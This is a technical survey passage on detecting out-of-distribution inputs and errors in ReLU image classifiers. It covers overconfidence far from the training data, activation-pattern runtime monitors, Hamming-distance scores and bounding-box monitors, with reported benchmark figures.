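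For region 110, the rows of W are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). They add up to zero, so y = (1, 1, 1) is a solution and the region is bounded. For region 111, the third row is (−1, −1) instead. No positive combination of the three rows is zero, so the region is unbounded.

If a network has fewer hidden units than inputs, some nonzero u always satisfies Wu = 0, and every region is unbounded. For example, in an MNIST network with 100 hidden units and 784 inputs, every activation pattern in the training data also occurs at inputs arbitrarily far away. Lying in an unbounded region therefore does not indicate an anomaly. Larger networks may have bounded regions, but checking requires solving the linear program. Ponomarchuk and colleagues did this for random networks with about 1,000 units. They warn that duplicate rows in W can produce wrong answers, and one standard solver failed because of numerical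 problems.

### Uncertainty measures that stop changing

Softmax confidence is only one way to measure uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, analyzed it along with three measures that can combine several networks:

- class variance, which measures how much the networks' probabilities differ
- predictive entropy, which measures how evenly their average prediction spreads over the classes
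- mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

The networks may come from separate training runs, which makes them an ensemble, or from Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units in one network.

Ulmer and Cinà let a single feature of the input grow while the others stay fixed. The input eventually enters an unbounded region of each network, where that network's probabilities converge, so all four measures converge too. Suppose that in an ensemble of five networks, three converge to a probability of 1 for class A and two to a probability of 1 for class B. The average prediction then approaches 60% to 40%, and its entropy approaches about 0.97 bits. If all five converge to class A, the entropy approaches 0, as it would for a clear-cut normal input. The theorem implies that uncertainty stops changing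 with distance far out, but the final level can be high or low. A detector catches such an input only if that level is high.

The proof assumes that V has no zero entries in the final region of any network. A zero entry means one feature has no effect on one logit. For example, decreasing x2 from the point (0.8, 0.6) leads to region 100, where the output is just x1. The confidence still settles, at 69%, but it continues to depend on x1. Under the assumption, it would become insensitive to every feature.

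Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the result on synthetic data that forms two interlocking crescents. For one network, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated the assumption. Large open areas of constant uncertainty appeared for a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble, but were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to give low confidence on noise. Their method, ACET, takes a noise image, changes each pixel by up to 0.3 to make the network's confidence as high as possible, and then trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on the altered image. On noise altered in this way, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 100%, compared with 11% for the ACET network, close to the ideal of 10%.

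ACET offers no guarantee far from the data, because a network trained with it is still a ReLU network. The median factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

The method has also performed poorly against attacks on other kinds of images. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained an ACET model for CIFAR-10, using their own architecture and a set of unrelated photographs instead of noise. The model separated SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 99.3%, but this fell to 4.6% after an attack that changed each SVHN pixel by at most 0.01.

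### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer replaces the final weights with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyzed the two-class case. Let φ be the values in the last hidden layer, and let the final weights have a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. A standard approximation gives the confidence 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), where

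z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far out on a ray, φ grows in proportion to t, as do the numerator and the square root, so their ratio approaches a constant. The confidence therefore approaches a limit below 100%, though not necessarily one close to 50%. On noise multiplied by 100, the mean confidence of a network that distinguishes two MNIST digits fell from 100% to 67.5%.

The proof doesn't extend to more than two classes, where the measurements are mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, a Bayesian last layer reduced the mean confidence to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for MNIST. Making all layers Bayesian lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6% but required much more computation.

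A second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a random term whose variance grows as t³. In the two-class case, z then shrinks like 1/√t, so the confidence tends to 50%, and with C classes it tends to 1/C. The proof also relies on approximations to the Bayesian average. The added term is tiny near the training data, so it hardly affects predictions there.

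### Density models and extra classes

A density model estimates how common inputs like x are in the training data. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) fit one mixture of Gaussians to normal images and another to a large collection of unrelated images. The final prediction averages the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for all K classes, weighted by the two densities. If the Gaussians for the unrelated images are all wider than those for normal images, the unrelated-image density is much the larger of the two far from the data, so the prediction approaches equal probabilities. Meinke and Hein prove that, for any chosen ε > 0, no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K beyond a distance they calculate.

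Meinke and colleagues later replaced the densities with a small ReLU network that separates normal images from others, and forced all its last-layer weights to be negative. The network's last hidden values are zero or positive and generally grow linearly along a ray. In an ordinary classifier this growth causes false confidence, but here the negative weights make the output fall without limit, so the estimated probability that the input is normal tends to 0.

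Other methods fit the density to the hidden values. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, relies on a theorem that such a density tends to 0 along almost every ray. The theorem requires the rows of V to be linearly independent, but in region 000 they aren't, and the hidden values there don't change with distance.

Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for anomalous inputs. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared hidden values, plus a constant. The squares grow faster than the ordinary logits, so the extra class has the largest logit far out on almost every ray. They compared this method with several others on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six more realistic test sets, including other image datasets and two kinds of ordinary noise. The FPR95 figures in the table use the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs.

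| Method | Prevents false confidence far out | CIFAR-10, far-away noise | CIFAR-10, realistic sets | CIFAR-100, realistic sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | no | 100.0% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Equal probabilities on unrelated images | no | 100.0% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | no | 20.0% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian mixture on hidden values | yes | 0.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
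| Extra class, squared hidden values | yes | 0.0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Both methods with a guarantee detect far-away noise perfectly, but their performance differs widely on the realistic sets. The two extra-class methods perform about equally on those sets, although only one has a guarantee. Their training on 300,000 unrelated images, which the Gaussian mixture did not have, probably accounts for most of their advantage.

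### Why the theorem says little about ordinary images

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. If its brightest pixel is 0.5, doubling the values reaches the limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem is more relevant to data without natural limits, such as a table of medical measurements where someone has entered a value in the wrong unit.

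Networks can still be overconfident within the pixel range. When Hein and colleagues brought the pixels of their scaled noise images back into the range from 0 to 1, ordinary networks had over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because a bounded image may never reach the part of a ray where the logits grow steadily.

It is even less informative about near-OOD images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 76% on CIFAR-100 images, which are no further out than its training data. ACET did not improve the AUROC for this pair, which was 85.6% without it and 85.2% with it. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 the anomalous data, the guaranteed method of Meinke and colleagues scored 76.6%, compared with 77.7% for an ordinary network. They left the earlier density model out of their comparison because in previous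 tests it had improved on training with unrelated images only for inputs very far from the normal data.

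## Comparing an input's activation pattern with those seen in training

Nearly every training example has its own activation pattern across the whole network, so a detector that required an exact match would flag almost every normal input. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) avoids this by comparing patterns in a single layer and accepting those that differ from a stored pattern in only a few bits. The monitor runs alongside an image classifier and warns when an input's pattern is not close to any pattern stored from training.

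### Building the monitor

The monitor leaves the trained network unchanged. Cheng and colleagues choose a ReLU layer close to the output, where units tend to respond to high-level features of the image. They run the training images through the network again, discard those it misclassifies, and record the layer's activation pattern for each of the others, keeping a separate set of patterns for each class.

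A single layer's activation pattern is much coarser than the whole network's. Two images can activate the same units in the last hidden layer but different units in earlier layers, so the inputs that share a last-layer pattern usually span many linear regions.

Cheng and colleagues define the comfort zone Z_c of class c as the set of patterns that differ from some recorded pattern for that class in at most γ bits (a Hamming distance of at most γ). At tolerance γ = 0, the zone contains only the recorded patterns. When the network assigns an input to a class, the monitor warns if the input's pattern lies outside that class's comfort zone. For example, a classifier may label a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern may be unlike any that cars produced in training.

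In the three-unit example, suppose again that all training inputs lie in the triangle, so the only recorded pattern is 110. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only this pattern. With γ = 1, it also accepts 010, 100 and 111. With γ = 2, it accepts every pattern except 001, which no input can produce, so it never warns.

The monitor stores a comfort zone as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one bit at a time, ends in yes or no, and merges branches that continue in the same way. A lookup tests each bit at most once, so the time it takes depends on the number of units rather than the number of stored patterns. To raise γ by one, the monitor applies one standard operation per unit, which makes the diagram ignore that unit's bit. For the pattern 110, ignoring the first bit gives 010 and 110, ignoring the second gives 100 and 110, and ignoring the third gives 110 and 111. Together these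 are the four patterns in the zone for γ = 1.

The diagrams can become very large, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 bits. For wider layers, they monitor only the units that most influence the class, measured by the size of the gradient of the class's output with respect to each unit. If the monitored layer feeds directly into the output layer, this gradient is the weight between the unit and the class. The monitor accepts either value for the remaining units.

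The pattern monitor can run out of memory on patterns much shorter than 200 bits. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, rebuilt it to compare it with their own monitor, which stores ranges of hidden values. They could build it for a layer of 40 units, but for a layer of 84 they ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. Even for the 40 units, the pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. Their own monitor took 8 and 2 seconds, although it watched four layers.

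The diagram causes this problem, since 60,000 patterns of 84 bits each take up only about 630 kilobytes as a plain list. Lookups in a list are slower because the detector must compare the new pattern with every stored one, but graphics processors can do many of these comparisons at once. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes this approach as the main advance in a later detector by Olber and colleagues, discussed below.

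### False alarms and missed errors

Cheng and colleagues choose γ with a labeled validation set, which should come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in operation. They raise γ step by step until a warning indicates that the network is probably wrong.

Their first experiment used a network for MNIST digits that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The monitor tracked all 40 units of the last hidden layer. It raised warnings on 7.66% of images at γ = 0, 2.01% at γ = 1 and 0.6% at γ = 2. The share of those warnings that were for misclassified images rose from 10.70% to 21.89% and then 31.66%.

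Multiplying the two percentages gives the errors caught as a share of all images. For γ = 0, this is 7.66% × 10.70% = 0.82%. Dividing this by the network's error rate of 1.19% gives the share of errors the monitor caught, about 69%. The table gives the corresponding counts for 10,000 images, of which the network got 119 wrong.

| γ | Images flagged | Errors caught | Share of all errors caught | Share of warnings that are errors | Correct decisions flagged |
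|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 10.70% | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 21.89% | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 31.66% | 41 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasize that at γ = 2 the monitor gives no warning 99.4% of the time and nearly a third of its warnings are correct. But it also misses 100 of the 119 errors. Lowering γ from 2 to 1 catches 25 more errors but flags 116 more correct decisions, about five for each extra error caught. Lowering it from 1 to 0 catches another 38 errors but flags 527 more correct decisions, about 14 for each. The best setting therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to interrupt a correct decision.

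The network misclassifies 1.19% of all images, and even at γ = 0, a flagged image is nine times as likely as a random one to be misclassified. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the monitor with a simpler rule, such as flagging the images on which the network is least confident, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patterns reveal errors that the network's output would not.

The patterns of one class also cluster closely. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion patterns. With γ = 2, each recorded pattern covers 821 of them, so the roughly 6,000 training images of one digit cover at most about 5 million, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Yet 99.4% of new images fell within the comfort zone of their predicted class.

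The second experiment used GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign and watched 21 of the 84 units in the last hidden layer. The percentages they report correspond to the following counts out of 240 images.

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of warnings that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 (32.92%) | 8 | 10.13% |
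| 1 | 36 (15.0%) | 7 | 19.44% |
| 2 | 17 (7.08%) | 7 | 41.17% |
| 3 | 11 (4.58%) | 6 | 54.54% |

Raising the tolerance γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 false alarms, and the monitor missed only two of the errors it had caught at γ = 0. But the final figure of 54.54% is based on only 11 warnings, so one error more or less would change it by nine percentage points. The share of all errors caught is unknown, because the published error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 signs, not just the stop sign. The result doesn't show how 43 monitors would perform together. Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on a network that picks out the car ahead on a highway, but gave no figures.

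The figures in both experiments come from validation images, the same kind of data the method uses to choose γ. The share of correct warnings will be similar in operation only if the inputs there resemble the validation images. A change in the warning rate can suggest that they don't. The MNIST monitor at γ = 2 should flag about 60 images in every 10,000. If it began to flag 200, the developers would have good reason to suspect that the inputs had changed and the network needed retraining, even if most of the warnings were false.

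### What the monitor guarantees

Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor offers a "sure guarantee", unlike statistical detectors. Whenever it warns, the input's pattern differs in more than γ monitored bits from every pattern recorded for that class. They expect this to make the monitor easier to certify for cars, because test data never fully match the real world and any claim about probabilities may be wrong there.

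The guarantee follows from the construction and holds for any input, but it concerns only the patterns. It doesn't guarantee that a decision with a warning is wrong or that one without a warning is right. At γ = 0, for example, 684 correct MNIST decisions triggered warnings. The guarantee also doesn't cover new images that differ only slightly from a training image, since a tiny change can flip several bits if the image lies close to several borders.

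In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tested monitors on a laboratory race track with a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. Small changes in daylight were enough to cause false alarms, and widening the comfort zone with validation data did not solve the problem. Cheng considers a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for driving. At ten images per second, that rate would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

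The robust version of the monitor widens the set of accepted patterns in a different way. For each training input, it considers every input that differs by at most Δ in each coordinate, and computes a lower and an upper bound on each monitored unit's pre-activation. This gives three cases:

- If the lower bound is above zero, the unit is on for all these inputs and its bit is 1.
- If the upper bound is zero or below, the unit is off for all of them and its bit is 0.
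- Otherwise the unit may be on or off, and the monitor accepts both values.

In the three-unit example with Δ = 0.2, inputs close to the training input (0.3, 0.4) have x1 between 0.1 and 0.5 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.6, so the first two units are always on. The third pre-activation, x1 + x2 − 1, lies between −0.7 and 0.1, so the third unit may be on or off. The robust monitor lets a bit differ only if a change this small could flip it, so it accepts 110 and 111. The original monitor with γ = 1 would also accept 010 and 100, although no input that close to (0.3, 0.4) produces them.

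Cheng proves that if the robust monitor warns, no training input lies within Δ of the new input in every coordinate. The same result holds if Δ limits changes in the values of an earlier hidden layer instead of the pixels. In deep networks, the bounds on the units' values are usually wider than necessary because they treat each unit's range as independent of the others. The proof still holds, but the monitor accepts some patterns that no input near the training data produces.

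On the race track, the robust version reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images per second, the average time between false alarms would rise from 16 to 80 seconds. According to Cheng, the monitor still detected unusual scenes, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, about as often as before, but the paper gives no detection rates. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but rarely gave any warnings.

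The proof rules out false alarms near the training data but doesn't guarantee detection. It also implies that if someone alters a training image by no more than Δ per pixel and causes the network to make a mistake, the robust monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm.

Cheng also describes monitors that record more than one bit per unit. Two bits can encode which of four intervals contains a unit's value, from 00 for the lowest to 11 for the highest. This keeps some of the information that an on/off pattern loses, but Cheng and colleagues point out in the 2023 tutorial that it makes Hamming distances hard to interpret. The neighboring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are not neighbors, differ in only one.

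### Novelty and error

The MNIST experiment counted a warning as correct if the network had made a mistake, whereas other researchers count it as correct if the input was new. Henzinger and colleagues, for instance, trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested whether monitors flagged images from the rest. They call this novelty detection, and use "failure prediction" for finding mistakes on familiar kinds of input.

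Detecting novel inputs and detecting wrong outputs are equivalent when the new inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, because every answer the network can give is then wrong. In most other cases they differ. A network may correctly classify a traffic sign in fog even if it was never trained on foggy images, and a monitor that flags the image as novel then rejects a correct decision. The network may also misclassify an ordinary sign in clear weather.

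Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, regard novelty as at best a rough proxy for error. They distinguish three reasons to reject an input:

- The system is operating outside the conditions its designers specified.
- The input doesn't come from the same source as the training data.
- The model is likely to get this input wrong.

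They illustrate these checks with a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The aircraft's position and attitude show whether it is on a normal landing approach, which is one of the specified operating conditions. Simple properties such as brightness can reveal images unlike the training data. Neither check requires running the network.

Dario and colleagues argue that any monitor that reads hidden layers belongs in the third category, whatever its designers call it. Unusual activity in a hidden layer may come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary input incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish between the two. They conclude that researchers should judge such monitors by whether the network's outputs were correct, and they cite Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka's monitor as one that meets this standard.

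If a pattern detector separates digits from photographs with a high AUROC, the patterns of the two differ, but the detector may still miss the digits that the network misreads, which are much closer to the training data. In the MNIST experiment, 37 of the 119 misread digits had exactly the same pattern in the last hidden layer as some training image of the class the network chose.

### Hamming distance and steps between regions

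A monitor with a fixed γ only accepts or rejects an input. The smallest γ at which it would accept the input gives a graded score, equal to the Hamming distance from its activation pattern to the nearest recorded one. When the pattern covers the whole network, this score also has a geometric meaning.

*Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Jamil, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the regions as points in a graph, called the dual graph, with a link between any two regions that share a face. The distance between two regions is the smallest number of faces crossed on a path from one to the other. Each crossing flips one bit of the activation pattern, so the Hamming distance between two regions' patterns, which is the number of bits that differ, is a lower bound on their distance in the graph.

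Modern networks have far too many regions to search for the exact number, so Jamil and colleagues use the Hamming distance instead. Liu, Cole and colleagues (2023) also use it in *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology*. They found that the Hamming distances between sample points were enough to recover the basic shape of the surface the points came from, such as whether it had a hole. Activation patterns therefore preserve some of the layout of the data, even in networks trained for unrelated tasks.

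For a network with one hidden layer, the Hamming distance equals the number of steps. In deeper networks it can be smaller than the number of steps, because the borders bend and a unit can switch on and off again along a straight line. This happens in the first section's three-unit network with the extra second-layer unit. Along the diagonal x1 = x2, starting just above the origin, the patterns are 1100, 1101, 1111 and 1110. The first and last differ in only one bit, but their regions don't touch, and getting from one to the other takes three steps.

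The rule that patterns one bit apart belong to neighboring regions is therefore safe only for a single hidden layer, although Jamil and colleagues and Liu and colleagues state it for deep networks. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates the same effect with a straight path on which two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region between them. A detector can reliably take a large Hamming distance as a sign of many borders between two inputs, but there may also be many borders when the distance is small.

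### Detecting adversarial images from selected bits

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify it. Jamil and colleagues looked for traces of such changes in the patterns of ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 17 ReLU layers and about 6.3 million ReLU outputs per image. They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and two sets of altered versions:

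- For the first set, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. The amount here was 0.01.
- The second set, DAmageNet, is a published collection of images made with an attack that draws a network's attention away from the relevant parts of the picture. Its images look more visibly altered.

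No single bit separated the original images from the altered ones. The best bits were on for roughly 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the detector combines many bits. With a threshold of 54%, for example, it selects each bit that is on for at least 54% of the originals and off for at least 54% of the altered images, or the reverse. It flags an image if fewer than half of the selected bits have the value typical of originals. This is equivalent to flagging an image when its Hamming distance from a single reference pattern is more than half the number of selected bits.

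Jamil and colleagues used 40,000 images of each kind to select the bits, 5,000 to choose the threshold and 5,000 for the final test. On the FGSM images, a threshold of 77% left only five bits, which gave 83% accuracy on the validation images. Lower thresholds added weaker bits but improved the combined vote. Accuracy peaked at 91.14% with a threshold of 51%. They chose 54%, which gave almost the same accuracy with far fewer bits, and reached 89.84% on the test images. For DAmageNet, they chose 61% and reached 90.81% on the test images.

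These accuracies apply to a test in which half of the images are adversarial. At the chosen FGSM threshold, the detector caught 96.0% of the altered validation images but also flagged 14.1% of the originals. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one in 148 flagged images would be adversarial.

The detector was also trained on 40,000 examples of the same attack it was tested on, which a real defender may not have. Jamil and colleagues did not test whether bits chosen for one attack reveal another, or whether the detector works against an attacker who knows which bits it uses. They leave open whether it responds to adversarial changes in particular or to any unusual image. They left a comparison with other detectors for later work.

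### Distance to the nearest training pattern

*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea to detect OOD images given to large networks. An image's score is the smallest Hamming distance between its pattern and any training pattern. Unlike the monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, this detector searches the patterns of all classes together.

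One argument for using on/off patterns is based on how ReLU networks train. When a ReLU unit is off for an example, the gradient of the error with respect to the unit's weights is zero, so the example doesn't change those weights. The pattern records which units could learn from the example. This explains why the pattern is relevant, but it doesn't show that the hidden units' values add no useful information.

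The layers of image networks are too large to compare bit by bit. One layer of VGG-16, for example, has 512 channels of 28 by 28 values, or 401,408 in total. Olber and colleagues keep only the largest value in each channel, which worked better than taking the average, and set that channel's bit to 1 if the value exceeds a percentile cutoff. This reduces the pattern to 512 bits. Because these bits no longer record whether individual units are on, two inputs can share a pattern without sharing a linear region or an affine map.

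The method requires choosing the layers, the percentile for each layer, the kind of pooling and the distance at which an image counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) for each layer. Olber and colleagues automate these choices by testing many combinations on a set of OOD images. They then combine the results from several layers, either by voting or by adding the scaled distances.

These choices greatly affect how well the detector works. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, report results for one layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Raising the percentile from 30 to 90 lowered the accuracy on MNIST digits from 83% to 64%, but raised it on random noise from 67% to 79%. No single setting was best for both, so a detector tuned on one kind of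 anomaly may perform poorly on another.

To account for this, each of the main experiments takes normal images from one dataset, OOD images for tuning from a second, and OOD images for the test from a third. Olber and colleagues ran 308 such combinations of seven datasets, with two networks and many competing detectors. For each normal dataset, the table shows the average AUROC of their detector and two strong competitors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method. ODIN uses the network's confidence after softening the probabilities and slightly changing the input. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the hidden values lie from the average for the nearest class, taking into account how the values vary together.

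| Normal data | VGG-16: patterns | VGG-16: ODIN | VGG-16: Mahalanobis | ResNet-50: patterns | ResNet-50: ODIN | ResNet-50: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 98.08% | 99.99% | 99.96% | 92.47% | 99.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.36% | 88.83% | 98.63% | 98.74% | 83.37% | 98.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.59% | 91.52% | 88.72% | 83.55% | 92.31% | 84.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.20% | 78.41% | 68.16% | 66.14% | 75.97% | 65.37% |
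| STL-10 | 95.20% | 89.13% | 91.04% | 80.53% | 88.86% | 75.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.89% | 74.94% | 84.34% | 83.28% | 83.16% | 81.75% |
| All | 91.37% | 86.50% | 88.36% | 85.67% | 85.61% | 84.59% |

On VGG-16, the pattern detector has the highest overall average by three percentage points. On ResNet-50, it leads ODIN by only 0.06 points, and this lead comes from the two sets of simple grayscale images. On the four sets of color photographs, ODIN is clearly better on three and about equal on the fourth. The pattern detector also does worse than ODIN on both CIFAR datasets with either network. The average depends heavily on which datasets the benchmark includes.

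The pattern detector has a clearer advantage in speed over some other methods. On a single graphics card, it took 8 milliseconds per image with VGG-16 and 15 with ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis method took 217 and 86 milliseconds respectively, and ODIN took 10 and 28. The fastest methods, which use little more than the network's output, took 2 to 3 milliseconds with VGG-16.

The comparison doesn't include the original monitor by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, which Olber and colleagues describe as too inefficient for modern networks. The benchmark also measures only novelty detection, not how often the detector flags normal images that the network misclassifies, so its results and the original monitor's MNIST results don't show which approach is better.

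### Examples of anomalies needed in advance

The four detectors differ in how much they must know about the anomalies they are meant to find.

| Detector | Data it needs from normal operation | Examples of anomalies it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with tolerance γ | training patterns, and labeled validation images to choose γ | none |
| Provably robust monitor | training inputs, and a chosen limit Δ on small changes | none |
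| Votes of selected bits | original images | images altered by the same attack (40,000 in the experiments) |
| Distance to nearest training pattern | training patterns | OOD images for tuning, which may differ from those it later meets |

The first two are easier to use where nobody knows what will go wrong, as in driving. The other two have more impressive results, but part of their success may come from the examples they used.

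Even a monitor that doesn't learn from anomalies has to be tested on some, because otherwise its developers can't tell how many it misses. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues complain that the field lacks a rigorous method for designing and validating such detectors, including principles for collecting the test data. They cite their own demonstration as a bad example, because it tested a digit classifier's monitor using only clothing images as anomalies.

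Recent monitors tend to summarize hidden activity instead of comparing whole patterns. *TERMon* (2026), a hardware monitor for small devices, tracks eight numbers, including the share of zeros after the first convolutional layer. This share depends only on how many units are off, so the patterns 110, 101 and 011 would look the same, but the device doesn't have to store any training patterns for this feature. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) is a small neural network that takes as input features computed from hidden values at several points in the main network. It takes 15 milliseconds per image, and its parameters occupy 5.2 megabytes.

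Some larger detectors still use on/off patterns as one component. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups training inputs by the Hamming distance between their patterns, then sets limits on the hidden values within each group.

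## Adding limits on hidden values: bounding-box detectors

An activation pattern records whether each unit is on, but discards useful information about how strongly it is on. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that OOD images drive some units in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier to far higher values than normal images do, which makes the network overconfident. They capped every value at a level that 90% of normal values stay below, then computed a common OOD score from the logits. This lowered FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images, from 58.4% to 31.4%.

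A bounding-box detector stores the smallest and largest value that each hidden unit reached on training data, and flags inputs whose hidden values fall outside these limits.

### The original box monitor

Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor in three steps, which they repeat for each class:

- They run the training images through the network and record the values in a hidden layer for each image that the network classifies correctly.
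- They group the images by these values with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centers. They raise k until another cluster hardly improves the fit.
- For each cluster, they store the minimum and maximum of every hidden value.

The limits of one cluster form a box with one dimension per unit. When the network assigns a new input to a class, the monitor accepts the decision if the hidden values lie inside at least one of that class's boxes. Otherwise it issues a warning. If the monitor covers several layers, each layer has its own boxes, and the hidden values must pass this test at every layer.

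Clustering keeps the boxes from covering large gaps in the data. Suppose the training inputs of the three-unit network form two groups, one near (0.1, 0.1) and the other near (0.9, 0.9). A single box around both groups also accepts (0.5, 0.5), where there is no training data, but a box around each group rejects it.

A box for d units is stored as 2d numbers, however many training images there are, and checking an input against it takes at most 2d comparisons. The method works with any activation function. Clustering is the slow part of building the monitor. On MNIST it took 159 seconds, in addition to the 8 seconds reported earlier for building the boxes.

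The monitor never warns about an input used to build it. Adding data can widen the boxes but never shrink them. Wider boxes reduce false alarms but may let more anomalies through. Users can also widen the boxes directly. In an MNIST test with five known and five unknown digits, widening them by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. The traffic sign dataset GTSRB had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for reliable limits, so Henzinger and colleagues widened those boxes by 10%.

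According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, Cheng's group independently had the same idea, for use in formal verification. Proving that a large image network never gives a dangerous output for any possible image is rarely feasible. A proof for the last few layers is much easier if it assumes that the values entering them stay inside a box. The monitor then checks this assumption for each image, and the proof applies whenever the monitor gives no warning.

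A box limits each value separately, so it can miss unusual combinations. Suppose the training inputs of the three-unit network lie along the diagonal of the unit square, with x1 and x2 never more than 0.1 apart. The input (0.9, 0.1) is within every limit, although no training input is near it. An "octagon", which also limits the sum and difference of each pair of values, would reject it.

Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons on one layer of an MNIST network. The octagons took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds and caught more unknown digits with fewer false alarms. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) also considered other shapes and chose boxes partly because they require little computation.

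The box monitor doesn't always outperform detectors that use the network's output. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) compared three monitors and found that the box monitor did best on GTSRB, while ODIN did best on CIFAR-10 and on more datasets overall.

### The inputs that a box accepts

Suppose the training inputs of the three-unit network fill the unit square. The pre-activations of the first two units then range from 0 to 1, and that of the third, x1 + x2 − 1, ranges from −1 to 1. A pattern detector accepts the distant input (8, 6) because it shares the pattern 111 with (0.8, 0.6). A bounding-box detector rejects it because its third pre-activation is 13, far above the limit of 1.

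Within one region, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so each limit is a linear inequality. Adding these inequalities to the ones that define the region leaves a convex polyhedron. In region 111, the box accepts the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In region 110, it accepts the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two triangles together make up the unit square.

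In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of such pieces when a box limits every pre-activation in the network. A unit can switch between on and off inside the box only if its limits lie on opposite sides of zero. If n units have such limits, the accepted inputs have at most 2^n patterns and therefore form at most 2^n pieces. In the example, only the third unit can switch, so there are at most two pieces.

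Limits on first-layer values can also reject the distant inputs for which ReLU networks give falsely confident outputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that a first-layer box accepts a bounded set exactly when the rank of the weight matrix W1 equals the number of inputs. If the rank is lower, some nonzero direction v satisfies W1 v = 0. Moving along v changes no hidden value in any layer, so no monitor of hidden values can detect it. If the rank equals the number of inputs, W1 x grows at least in proportion to the length of x and eventually exceeds a limit.

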